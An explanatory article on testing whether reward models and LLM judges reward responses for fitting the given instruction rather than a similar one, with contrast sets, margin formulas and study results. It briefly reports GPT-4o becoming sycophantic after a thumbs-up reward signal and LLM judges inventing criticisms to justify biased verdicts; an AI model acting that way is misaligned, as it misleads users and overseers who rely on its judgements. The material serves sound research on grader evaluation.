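# Checking whether an AI's output answers the given instruction rather than a similar one

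## What does it mean to answer this instruction and not a similar one?

A large language model is a program that takes a written instruction, or prompt, and writes a response. Models write far more responses than people can read, so developers use other programs to do much of the scoring. Those programs can give a high score to a response that is well written and true but answers a slightly different instruction. One way to catch this mistake is to change the instruction slightly and check whether the response's score changes.

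*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair of similar questions about colour. One asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, which describe the mixing of inks, and its answer is cyan, magenta and yellow. The other asks for the three in additive colour models, which describe the mixing of light, and its answer is "They're red, green, and blue." Both answers are short and fluent, and each is correct for its own question but would be wrong for the other.

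The two answers fail in different ways. The first contains the word "subtractive", so it is still true as a reply to the additive question, but it is no use there. A fact-checker who saw only the answer would pass it. The second is neither true nor false without a question, because "they" has nothing to refer to. Checking whether a response answers an instruction therefore requires reading both.

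The words of an instruction don't always settle what it asks for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, says to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the content changed. Mistakes are harder to catch in the essay case. A model that treats "improve the flow of my essay" as "improve my essay" may rewrite the argument and return a better essay than the writer asked for, and a marker who checks only whether the essay is better will approve it.

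The given instruction is the one the response was supposed to answer. A neighbouring instruction is a request that differs slightly from it but calls for a different response.

### Graders and what they reward

A grader is any automatic scorer of responses. Some graders are simple programs, such as word counters. Most of the difficulty lies with two other kinds, reward models and LLM judges.

A reward model takes an instruction and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference pairs, each with one instruction, two responses and a record of which response a person (or another AI) preferred. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. As Shen and colleagues point out, this teaches the model to rank responses but never explicitly teaches it to rank instructions. The colour example calls for comparing the same answer under two questions, whereas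 each training pair compares two answers to the same question. If the preferred responses in the training data also tend to be longer or tidier, a reward model can get many pairs right by learning what a preferred response usually looks like.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade responses. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define it as a strong model combined with a way of prompting it. The judge usually receives one instruction with two responses and picks the better one. Other judges score one response at a time. One such prompt, in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), instructs the judge to write a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10, considering usefulness, relevance, correctness, thoroughness, creativity and level of detail. Relevance depends on what the user asked, but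 a judge could assess thoroughness and creativity without seeing the instruction, and the list doesn't rank relevance above them.

Generic quality is whatever makes a response look good regardless of the request, such as fluency, length, tone and formatting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, which determine how good an answer is for the query, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only accompany good answers in the training data. The two distinctions differ slightly, because factuality is causal in the paper's account, yet the sentence about cyan, magenta and yellow is factual under either colour question. A grader that ignored length and style and rewarded true statements could therefore still fail to tell the two questions apart.

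People find it easier to agree on whether a response follows an instruction than on its overall quality. Zeng and colleagues cite two earlier collections of judged responses on which human annotators agreed 66% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On their own collection of 419 pairs, in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, expert annotators agreed 94% of the time. Part of that gap is by design, because Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote pairs in which neither response was objectively better. The result still suggests that whether a response did what was asked often has a definite answer, even when people disagree about which response they prefer.

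What a grader rewards matters partly because graders rank models. *reWordBench* (2025), a test of reward models on altered inputs, prompts a judge to build a leaderboard of language models by deciding which of two responses humans would prefer. A model can rank higher on such a leaderboard by writing likeable responses. Zeng and colleagues similarly warn that weak judges may promote models that are better at imitating an effective assistant than at carrying out the task.

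Developers also use graders to choose among responses. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses to one instruction, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that some response has an odd feature the grader overrates, and Srivastava and colleagues note that rare spurious features typically turn up at large N.

The most important use is in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Shen and colleagues conclude that the reward function "inevitably dictates the behavior of the resultant chatbot". If polished responses get higher scores, the chatbot learns to write polished responses.

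OpenAI had a public failure of this general kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, meaning that it fitted its answers to users' views or wishes at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. OpenAI's rules discourage such behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models obey their developers' published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which made the model more sycophantic. A thumbs-up measures approval rather than polish, but it has the same defect as a score for polish, because a user can give it to a response that pleases them without doing the job.

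*R-Align* (2026) finds that even judges built on models as capable as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 can still pick the right response for the wrong reason, though larger and more advanced models do so less than smaller ones. Accuracy scores don't reveal this, because most of the judges score around 90% on one popular benchmark regardless of how sound their reasoning is. Reading a judge's written explanation helps only partly, because judges without explicit constraints often make up criticisms to justify a biased verdict, according to *RubricBench* (2026).

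### Changes that should alter the answer and changes that should not

Even if a response's score should depend on the instruction, it should not change every time the instruction is reworded. "What are the primary colours in the additive model?" and "Which colours are primary in the additive model?" are the same request in different words. A rewording that calls for the same response is a paraphrase, and a paraphrase should leave the score unchanged.

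Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, named these two demands using terms from software testing. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the output. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should shift the output in a known direction. The size of the edit does not decide which test applies. "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" differ by one word and need separate answers, while "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?" also differ by one word but can share an answer.

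The same type of edit can matter in one task and not in another, so whoever builds the test has to understand the task first. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines and expected a program that detects positive or negative feeling to return the same result, since a complaint about a flight to Cuba is still a complaint if the flight goes to Canada. They also took pairs of questions with the same meaning, such as two ways of asking for the population of England, and changed England to Turkey in one of them. They expected a program that detects duplicate questions to stop labelling these pairs as duplicates.

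Some details in an instruction plainly do not matter to the answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, gives an example (OpenAI, 2025). A user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem from 1 to 5, says the student's name is Mike, and gets a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. A second 5 complies with the rules, and a 4.5 violates them. The name is part of the instruction, so a grader that changed its score whenever the instruction changed would get this wrong.

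A user's stated opinion is usually irrelevant to the answer, because it only signals what the user would like to hear. Someone who asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they believe it is should get the same verdict as someone who adds nothing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision of the rules that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. But an opinion is relevant when it tells the model what to do. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." The right response is a case for taxes. If the user had said taxes were good and issued the same challenge, the right response would have been a case against taxes.

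Anyone who tests with paraphrases must also check that they keep the original meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models whether to deal first with a living subject or with an object. To test whether wording affected the answers, the researchers had one model rewrite 285 prompts, keeping every number, option and physical detail. Two other models independently checked every rewrite for equivalent meaning, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. After this check 262 prompts remained, and the researchers read 50 of those and found no change of meaning. On the remaining prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living subject first. If the researchers had kept the rejected rewrites, about one in twelve, a model that rightly responded to a changed meaning might have looked unstable.

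Graders are not always so consistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines reward models that score a trajectory, a recorded course of action, against a task described in words. The score should be the same for any equivalent wording of the task, but it varied enough that the researchers tried averaging scores over several paraphrases. Averaging requires an extra query for each wording, and it removed only part of the variation.

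A tester needs both tests to show that a grader responds to what the instruction means. The score should drop when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. A grader that ignores the instruction passes every paraphrase test, because rewording the instruction cannot change its score. A grader that reacts to any difference in wording may do well on neighbouring instructions, but its scores also change when the meaning stays the same.

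### Where the idea comes from

Changing an input slightly and watching the output is a method that predates chatbots. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) trace it to the minimal pair in linguistics. A minimal pair is two words that differ by a single sound and mean different things, which shows that the sound matters in that language. The paper introduced the contrast set, a small group of test items made by slightly changing one original, usually so that the correct answer changes. In one example, the original is a pair of photographs with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly" to "differently" makes the statement false.

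Gardner and colleagues studied a problem similar to that of polish: models can score well by exploiting gaps in a test set. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appeared where the first sentence implied the second, so a model could use the word to guess the answer without working out how the sentences were related. A contrast set keeps most of the original example but changes the correct answer, so a model that relies on such shortcuts loses points. Across ten datasets, leading models of the day lost between about 5 and 26 points. Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves on four of the datasets and lost at most 7, so greater difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the models' losses.

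These scores come from 2020 systems and are weak evidence about current ones, but two of the paper's cautions still apply. First, contrast sets are nearly the reverse of adversarial examples, which alter an input so that the model's answer changes when the correct answer has not. Second, a contrast set can expose failures but can't show that a model is free of them, because it tests only a few of the possible neighbours. Shen and colleagues credit this work as the inspiration for their paired instructions, which apply the method to models that grade answers instead of models that answer questions.

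Early research on dialogue is a second source of this idea. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural network on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles and found that it often gave generic replies. Its top reply was "I don't know" when asked its name, its age or what it was doing. More specific replies, such as "My name is Robert", were among its candidates but ranked well below. The network had learned to choose the most probable reply given the message, which favored replies that suit almost any message. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that because "I don't know" can follow any question, it is hard to guess the question from the reply.

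The remedy was to subtract what a reply earns regardless of the message. Write p(reply | message) for the probability of a reply given the message, and p(reply) for its probability when the message is unknown. Li and colleagues ranked replies by

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply),

where λ sets how heavily to penalise generic replies. When λ is 1, Bayes' theorem makes this equal to log p(message | reply) − log p(message). The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so preferring the reply most specific to the message amounts to preferring the reply from which one could best guess the message.

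On a set of Twitter conversations, a version that used the guessing side of the equation raised the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.107 to 0.270, and its replies overlapped more with those people had written. The version that subtracted p(reply) directly tended to select ungrammatical replies, because fluent sentences, like empty phrases, are probable whatever the message, and so were penalized too. Li and colleagues avoided this by applying the penalty only to the opening words of each reply.

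## How is fit to one instruction scored against its neighbours?

Li and colleagues ranked each reply by its score for the message minus the score it would get regardless of the message. The same idea works for any grader that returns a number. R(x, y) is the score a grader gives response y under instruction x. If two neighbouring instructions, A and B, have good responses a and b respectively, the grader can score each response under each instruction, which gives four scores.

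### Two comparisons and a margin

Shen and colleagues define two pass-or-fail tests on these scores. In the response comparison, the instruction stays fixed, and the grader passes if R(A, a) > R(A, b). In the instruction comparison, the response stays fixed, and the grader passes if R(A, a) > R(B, a). Random guessing would pass each test about half the time.

A pass can be narrow or wide. The instruction margin records how wide: it is a response's score under the given instruction minus its score under neighbouring instructions. With several neighbours, x₁ to x_K, a tester can subtract either their average or their maximum:

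mean margin = R(x, y) − average of R(x₁, y), …, R(x_K, y)

hardest-neighbour margin = R(x, y) − largest of R(x₁, y), …, R(x_K, y)

Suppose a grader gives the answer about cyan, magenta and yellow a 7 under its own question, a 4 under a question about additive colour models, a 6 under one about the primary colours in painting, and a 2 under one about the states of matter. The mean margin is then 3 and the hardest-neighbour margin is 1. The hardest-neighbour margin is stricter but more fragile. Adding neighbours can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and if one supposed neighbour is really a paraphrase of the original question, the margin drops to about zero however good the response is.

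Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) report a version of each in *Poolwise*, a study of how reward-model scores compare between prompts. One is the average drop in a response's score under wrong instructions, measured in standard deviations of the model's ordinary scores so that models with different scales can be compared. The other is the share of responses that score higher under their own instruction than under every wrong one, and so have a positive hardest-neighbour margin.

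### What each comparison cancels

A response can score well for reasons unrelated to how it fits the instruction. To see which reasons survive each comparison, suppose that a score is the sum of three parts:

R(x, y) = q(y) + b(x) + f(x, y)

The term q(y) is generic quality, the points a response gets under any instruction. The term b(x) is leniency, the points any response gets under that instruction. The remaining term, f(x, y), is fit, the points that depend on pairing this response with this instruction. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits reward into the sum of a prompt-free reward and a prompt-related reward.

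Substituting the three parts into the response comparison gives

R(A, a) − R(A, b) = [q(a) − q(b)] + [f(A, a) − f(A, b)].

Leniency has gone, because both scores come from the same instruction. Generic quality is still there, so a sufficiently polished b beats a on A's own question. The instruction comparison has the opposite weakness:

R(A, a) − R(B, a) = [b(A) − b(B)] + [f(A, a) − f(B, a)].

How polished the response is cannot affect this result, because the same response is scored under both instructions. But a grader that scores every response higher under instruction A will pass even if it cannot tell which instruction a response was written for.

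Using all four scores removes both problems. Take the response comparison for each instruction and add the two differences:

[R(A, a) − R(A, b)] + [R(B, b) − R(B, a)] = f(A, a) − f(A, b) + f(B, b) − f(B, a)

The quality of a is added once and subtracted once, as is the quality of b, so both cancel. Each instruction's leniency cancels inside its own bracket, which leaves only fit. Statisticians call this quantity an interaction contrast or a difference in differences. Adding the two instruction comparisons instead gives the same number, since the same four scores appear with the same signs.

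The colour questions make a convenient example. These scores are invented.

| | a: cyan, magenta and yellow | b: red, green and blue |
|---|---|---|
| A: subtractive question | 7 | 8 |
| B: additive question | 4 | 9 |

The grader gets A wrong, because it gives the red, green and blue answer 8 and the correct answer 7. It gets B right by 5 points. The sum is −1 + 5 = 4, which is positive, so the grader uses the instruction. If fit is symmetric, meaning that the right answer has the same advantage in fit under both questions, that advantage is half the sum, or 2 points. Generic quality must then favour b by 3 points, since 2 − 3 = −1 under A and 2 + 3 = 5 under B. The grader still picks the wrong answer to A because b's 3-point advantage in generic quality outweighs the correct answer's 2-point advantage in fit.

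A developer who used this grader to choose between the two answers to A would get the wrong one, even though the sum is positive. The sum is still useful for diagnosis, because it suggests that the error comes from the grader's preference for certain answers rather than a failure to take the question into account.

Even the diagnosis depends on assuming symmetry, because the four scores determine the total fit effect but not how it divides between the two instructions. They are equally consistent with a grader that detects no difference in fit under A and a 4-point difference under B, with b ahead by only 1 point on generic quality. This alternative is somewhat plausible. Answer a contains the word "subtractive", which clashes with a question about additive models, so a grader could mark it down under B by matching words. Answer b contains no such clue, so a grader would have to know something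 about colour to mark it down under A.

Nothing in ordinary training pushes a reward model to drop the q(y) term. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses what reward models learn when people judge responses without full attention. If raters systematically prefer familiar formats or concise answers, a single score for each response can represent that preference perfectly, so the model's fit would not reveal that the score reflects a habit of the raters. The preference reverses the ranking whenever it outweighs the difference that the raters did attend to, as happens under A in the example.

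Real scores need not be sums. LLM judges often score on a short scale and mostly use the top of it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open models to rate responses from 1 to 5, the median expected rating was between 4.62 and 4.89. A judge that already scores this high can add little for a response that fits its instruction well. If the invented grader could not go above 8, the additive answer would get 8 under its own question and the sum would fall from 4 to 3, even though the grader understood the questions just as well. But when a grader passes both instruction comparisons, as this one does, or both response comparisons, the sum stays positive under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order.

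### Why scores from different instructions may not be comparable

Leniency would matter little if it were small or if training controlled it. For most reward models, training does not control it. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ as

p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Now add a constant C(x) to every score under instruction x. It appears in both terms and cancels, so the predicted probability and the training loss stay exactly as they were.

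Suppose the invented grader is a reward model and we add 10 to both scores under the additive question, making them 14 and 19. Bradley–Terry training does not favour either version of the model. Every response comparison comes out as before, and the four-score sum is still 4. But the cyan answer now scores 14 under the wrong question and 7 under its own, so the grader fails an instruction comparison it used to pass.

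*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The paper shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and, in the standard form of RLHF, lead to the same optimal chatbot. A developer can therefore ignore this difference when ranking responses to one prompt or training a chatbot, but not when comparing scores between prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, says that if the training data contain comparisons only within each domain, a comparison across domains is "not grounded". If the two responses in every training pair answer the same instruction, each instruction is a small domain of its own.

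One can force the constant to take a definite value. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed to do so because they combined the scores of several reward models, and a median is meaningless if each model has its own constant. They added a small penalty,

η · (R(x, y⁺) + R(x, y⁻))²,

which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards being centred on zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which preference data to collect, uses the same penalty. But it settles the constant by convention. Two excellent responses to one instruction and two dreadful responses to another would both be pulled towards an average of zero. A score then says roughly how a response compares with the training responses to similar instructions, and not how good it is in absolute terms.

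Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on ratings of single responses do not have this freedom, because shifting their scores would make the predicted ratings wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models in both ways on the same data. When the instruction was replaced with a random wrong one, scores fell by about 2.8 standard deviations for the models trained on ratings and by about 2.0, still far from zero, for those trained with Bradley–Terry. The constants could mathematically take any value, but that does not mean they vary widely in practice.

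There is evidence that differences in average score between instructions carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separate responses. The human-rated helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which should not have happened if the averages were noise. A prompt's average score reflects not only leniency but also how good the responses to that prompt tend to be, which is presumably the useful part.

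A cleaner test for leniency is to score the same uninformative reply under different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." This reply suits every prompt about equally, so any difference in its score should come mostly from the prompt. They scored it under each original prompt and under three related prompts written by a language model. For five of seven reward models, the reply scored highest under the original prompt about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. For the other two, it did so 43% and 47% of the time. Those two models favour the original prompts to some extent whatever the response, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the instruction is leniency.

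When the wrong prompts were random ones from the same dataset, all seven models were at chance, but leniency could still be large. If every prompt is equally likely to be the original or the substitute, leniency averages out over the test set while still distorting individual comparisons. This averaging can't be relied on when the wrong prompts are rewritten neighbours, because originals and rewrites may differ systematically in style.

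The tester can also use the uninformative reply, y₀, to remove the effect of leniency by replacing each score R(x, y) with R(x, y) − R(x, y₀). An instruction comparison then doesn't require a good response to the neighbour. The corrected comparison is the four-score sum with y₀ in place of b, and it is reliable only to the extent that y₀ fits both instructions equally.

### From scores to probabilities

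A language model can grade responses without any reward training, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. The natural score is log p(y | x), the log probability that the model would write response y when given instruction x. The probabilities of all responses to an instruction must add up to 1, so their scores cannot all shift by an arbitrary constant for each instruction.

What they do contain is generic quality, because fluent, common sentences are probable under many instructions. Li and colleagues' correction, with λ set to 1, subtracts log p(y), the response's log-probability when the instruction is unknown. As with messages and replies, Bayes' theorem gives the result a second form:

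log p(y | x) − log p(y) = log p(x | y) − log p(x).

Each side equals the pointwise mutual information between the instruction and the response. The left side measures how much more probable the instruction makes the response, and the right side measures how much more probable the response makes the instruction. A response that would be equally likely after any instruction scores zero. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a measure similar to the right side but without probabilities. They reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response and measure how far the reconstruction is from the actual summary.

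Because p(y) is an average of p(y | x) over all possible instructions, weighted by how common they are, nobody can compute it exactly. Testers can settle for a short list instead. Let x₁, …, x_n be candidate instructions, including the given one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that x_i produced the response:

p(x_i | y) = p(y | x_i) p(x_i) / [p(y | x₁) p(x₁) + … + p(y | x_n) p(x_n)]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would give the cyan answer with probability 0.30 under the subtractive question and 0.01 under the additive one. If the two questions are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of the subtractive question is 0.30/0.31, or about 97%. If the additive question is nine times as common, the posterior drops to 77%. Equal priors make more sense for judging compliance, because the tester already knows which instruction the user gave, and a response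 should not lose marks for answering an unusual request.

The list of candidates matters as much as the prior. Adding a paraphrase of the subtractive question, under which the answer is just as probable, lowers the posterior for the original wording from 97% to 49%. The response is no worse, but two correct instructions now split the probability, so paraphrases should be left out or counted together. The posterior also measures only how well the response fits one candidate relative to the others. A response with a probability of one in a million under the given instruction and one in a billion under its only neighbour gets a posterior of 99.9%, although it may be a terrible answer to both. Because log-probabilities add up over the words of a response, many tiny differences in a long response can push the posterior close to 0 or 1.

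A tester could also turn reward-model scores into a posterior by using exp(R(x_i, y)) in place of p(y | x_i). Under the additive assumption, generic quality q(y) cancels because it multiplies every term equally. Leniency doesn't cancel, so it acts like an unintended prior that makes some instructions look like more probable sources for every response.

With a single neighbour, the probabilistic version reduces to the instruction margin. Subtracting the pointwise mutual information for B from that for A leaves log p(y | A) − log p(y | B), because log p(y) cancels. *PromptCD* (2026) uses a weighted form of this difference while a model is writing, favouring words that are likely under a prompt for the desired behaviour and unlikely under a prompt for the opposite. When the weight is 1, this is the difference between two pointwise mutual information values, so it depends on which opposite prompt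 the developer picks, although the paper describes it as equivalent to maximising mutual information.

### How to make a neighbour

The easiest neighbour is another instruction drawn at random from the same dataset. It catches little beyond graders that ignore the instruction altogether, because a recipe is obviously a bad answer to a question about tax. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried random prompts within 10% of the original's length, so that a change in length could not explain a change in score.

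Retrieval finds closer neighbours among real instructions. A program represents each instruction as a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Shen and colleagues keep pairs whose similarity lies between 0.75 and 0.9. The lower limit excludes unrelated instructions, and the upper limit is meant to exclude paraphrases. Zeng and colleagues take the most similar instruction whose similarity is below a ceiling. For "Calculate the surface area of a cube from the given side length 4", their method found a question about how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The correct response to the first is 96, and the correct response to the second is a general formula.

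Similarity between instructions is a rough guide to whether they need different answers. In one pair from Shen and colleagues, each instruction is to paraphrase a different tweet, but both tweets report that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in an American football draft. The two reference answers are "My boy EJ Manuel being the 1st QB picked" and "EJ Manuel selected as the 1st QB in the 2013 NFL Draft". Each would be a passable paraphrase of the other tweet, so a grader that fails on this pair has made only a small mistake. People, too, got nearly one in five of a sample of these comparisons wrong, which is perhaps unsurprising given pairs like this.

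A language model can generate neighbouring instructions. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 an instruction and asked for a different but highly relevant one. The correct response to the new instruction had to be as similar as possible to the correct response to the original, yet wrong for the original instruction. For example, GPT-4 turned a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" into one about "bigger fish to fry". This method gives the tester more control than retrieval does, but Zeng and colleagues found the results less varied because GPT-4 often just replaced a phrase with a related one. Sometimes it also changed the meaning too little. In one of their examples, a question about why we feel remorse over actions we see as immoral became one about why we feel guilt over behaviour we believe is unethical, and most good answers to the first would also answer the second.

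The most controlled method is to change one requirement and leave the rest alone. If an evaluator replaces "in fewer than 50 words" with "in more than 100 words", a word counter can prove that no response satisfies both. The method's coverage is limited because such proof is possible only for requirements that a program can check.

When a neighbouring instruction is made by deleting a requirement, any response that satisfies the original also satisfies the neighbour. A list that satisfies "Name three red fruits" also satisfies "Name three fruits", so a grader that only checks compliance should give it full marks under both. Such a grader can distinguish the two instructions only when a response breaks the deleted requirement, as a list of three fruits that includes bananas does. Comparing the response's probability under each instruction can still detect the deletion, since a model is more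 likely to list only red fruits when the instruction asks for them.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, use deletion in this way to train small models. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed response, they compute

δ_i = log p(token | full instruction) − log p(token | instruction without constraint i),

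where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before it. A positive value means that constraint i made the token more likely. They add up the values for all the constraints and use the total as part of the reward.

A simpler design would delete all the constraints at once and take a single difference. The two designs agree when constraints act independently, but not when they overlap. For example, an instruction might ask for a letter that is formal and is for a judge. If either requirement alone raises the log-probability of the word "Respectfully" by 2, and both together also raise it by 2, then deleting both lowers it by 2. Deleting only one changes nothing, because the other still raises it by 2, so the one-at-a-time total is 0. Such overlap, or its opposite, is evidently common. On 15,450 prompts with five to ten constraints, Zheng and colleagues found that the two totals had opposite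 signs for 31.9% of tokens.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each design. Deleting one constraint at a time gave an average of 51.4% on seven benchmarks, while deleting all of them and deleting random groups each gave 50.5%. A fourth design, which compared each constraint on its own with no constraints, gave 48.7%. The differences among the first three are small, and the training procedure clips extreme values, so these results do not establish which design measures fit best. The disagreement over signs is more informative, because it shows that two reasonable ways of removing requirements from the same instruction often give opposite results on whether the requirements helped or hurt a given word.

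### Checking the neighbours and reading the score

Whichever method produces the neighbours, the tester has to check that they need different responses. For the four-score sum, the tester must confirm both that a is a poor answer to B and that b is a poor answer to A, since the fruit example shows that checking one direction is not enough. When Zeng and colleagues checked their pairs by hand, they also found mistakes in the supposedly good responses. In the cube example, the model that answered the given instruction had produced 144, which they replaced with 96.

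Paraphrases provide a baseline for judging the size of a margin. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a model write three rewordings of each of 519 prompts and discarded the 50 prompts for which it produced no valid rewordings. A second model judged that 90% of the remaining rewordings preserved the task. For seven reward models, rewording accounted for 1% to 5% of the total variation in scores, so new wording alone does not explain how these models' scores change when the instruction is wrong.

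The choice of neighbour can change which grader looks best. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far six reward models' scores dropped on average, first with random wrong prompts and then with related prompts that asked for something else. The figures are in standard deviations of each model's ordinary scores.

| Reward model | Random prompts | Related prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 1.90 |
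| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 2.55 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 1.77 |
| URM | 3.25 | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

ArmoRM has the largest margin when the wrong prompts are random but only the fourth largest when they are related. Tulu 3's response to the two kinds of prompt is weak and about equal. Much of ArmoRM's advantage comes from rejecting responses that are far off topic, so a test with only random prompts would make it look like the model most sensitive to the instruction. The two colour questions differ by one important word, and the related prompts are fairly distant by that standard, so margins could be even smaller with the closest neighbours.

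A detail of input formatting can matter more than the choice of neighbour. Most of these models expect a special marker at the end of the response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the margin under random prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five models that use one. A low margin may mean that the tester formatted the input incorrectly, which is worth ruling out before attributing the result to the grader.

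## Do graders notice when the instruction changes?

In an early test, Shen and colleagues built a set of paired instructions called Contrast Instructions, and the reward models they trained did little better on it than guessing. Later tests are more encouraging, but graders also change their verdicts when an instruction is merely reworded, and sometimes when nothing has changed.

### Contrast Instructions

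Shen and colleagues drew their pairs from four datasets, one each for answering questions from the Stack Exchange websites, translating, summarising articles and paraphrasing tweets. Each pair has two similar instructions and the response people preferred for each. In one pair, the questions are what RAM and ROM stand for in computing, so "Random Access Memory" correctly answers only the first.

They then trained one reward model on each dataset and another on all four together, using the ordinary method and starting from LLaMa-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For a human baseline, three of the researchers judged 100 random items and took the majority vote. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each grader got right, averaged over the four datasets.

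| Grader | Response comparison | Instruction comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Standard reward models, one per dataset | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Standard reward model, all four datasets | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| Reward models with two fixes | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Reward models trained on contrast pairs | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The standard single-dataset models picked the preferred response in 75.6% of the datasets' ordinary test pairs, where people liked one response better than the other. They did much worse on the response comparison, which also compares two responses to one instruction. People had liked both responses in a contrast pair, each as a response to its own instruction, so knowing what a preferred response usually looks like does little to help a model choose between them.

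The standard models got 60.1% of response comparisons right on tweets but only 47.7% on summaries. In the summary pair that Shen and colleagues print, one article is about a woman who lost her home in a storm and the other is about a couple who had fertility treatment. Matching the names would be enough to tell which summary belongs to which article.

The 53.6% result for response comparisons is better evidence that the models made little use of the instruction than the result for instruction comparisons. Bradley–Terry training allows all the scores under an instruction to shift by a constant, so a reward model that matched responses to instructions well could still score near 50% on instruction comparisons if those constants were large. The constants don't affect response comparisons, but differences in generic quality between the two responses can also move that result towards 50%. The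 four-score sum would have removed both problems, but each of Shen and colleagues' measures uses only two of the four scores.

The researchers tried two fixes that need little extra computation. ConvexDA changes the training data. It makes five variants of each example by swapping words in the responses for synonyms, then trains on one variant that lies at the edge of the group when the variants are plotted by meaning. RewardFusion changes the scoring by averaging a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together, the two fixes raised the results to 57.3% and 54.1%. The small gains are not surprising, because neither fix shows the reward model one response under two instructions.

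Training on contrast pairs does show the model this, and it helped more. Shen and colleagues call the comparison unfair, since the training and test items had the same format. Even so, accuracy on the ordinary test pairs rose by only one point, from 75.6% to 76.6%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen almost no difference between the two kinds of reward model.

To test whether this difference matters for chatbots, Shen and colleagues trained two on Stack Exchange questions, one with a standard reward model and one with a reward model trained on contrast pairs. Human raters compared the two chatbots' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the contrast-trained chatbot's answer 42.2% of the time and the standard chatbot's answer 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. They found 52% of the contrast-trained chatbot's answers acceptable, against 44% of the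 standard chatbot's.

Raters then scored three qualities separately. Usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while factuality (49.1% and 50.0%) and relevance (92.4% and 92.2%) barely changed. Raters judged relevance only by whether an answer was on topic, and an answer to a similar question usually is. Usefulness, defined as being a useful and direct answer to the instruction, is closer to compliance, but it also reflects some general quality. The experiment therefore does not establish how much of the gain came from better matching. Some of it could also have come from the extra training data that the contrast pairs provided.

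### Taking the question away

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the instruction altogether. They studied reward models that score step-by-step solutions to maths problems. These models learn from solutions marked right or wrong, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so it doesn't have the free constant that complicates Bradley–Terry models.

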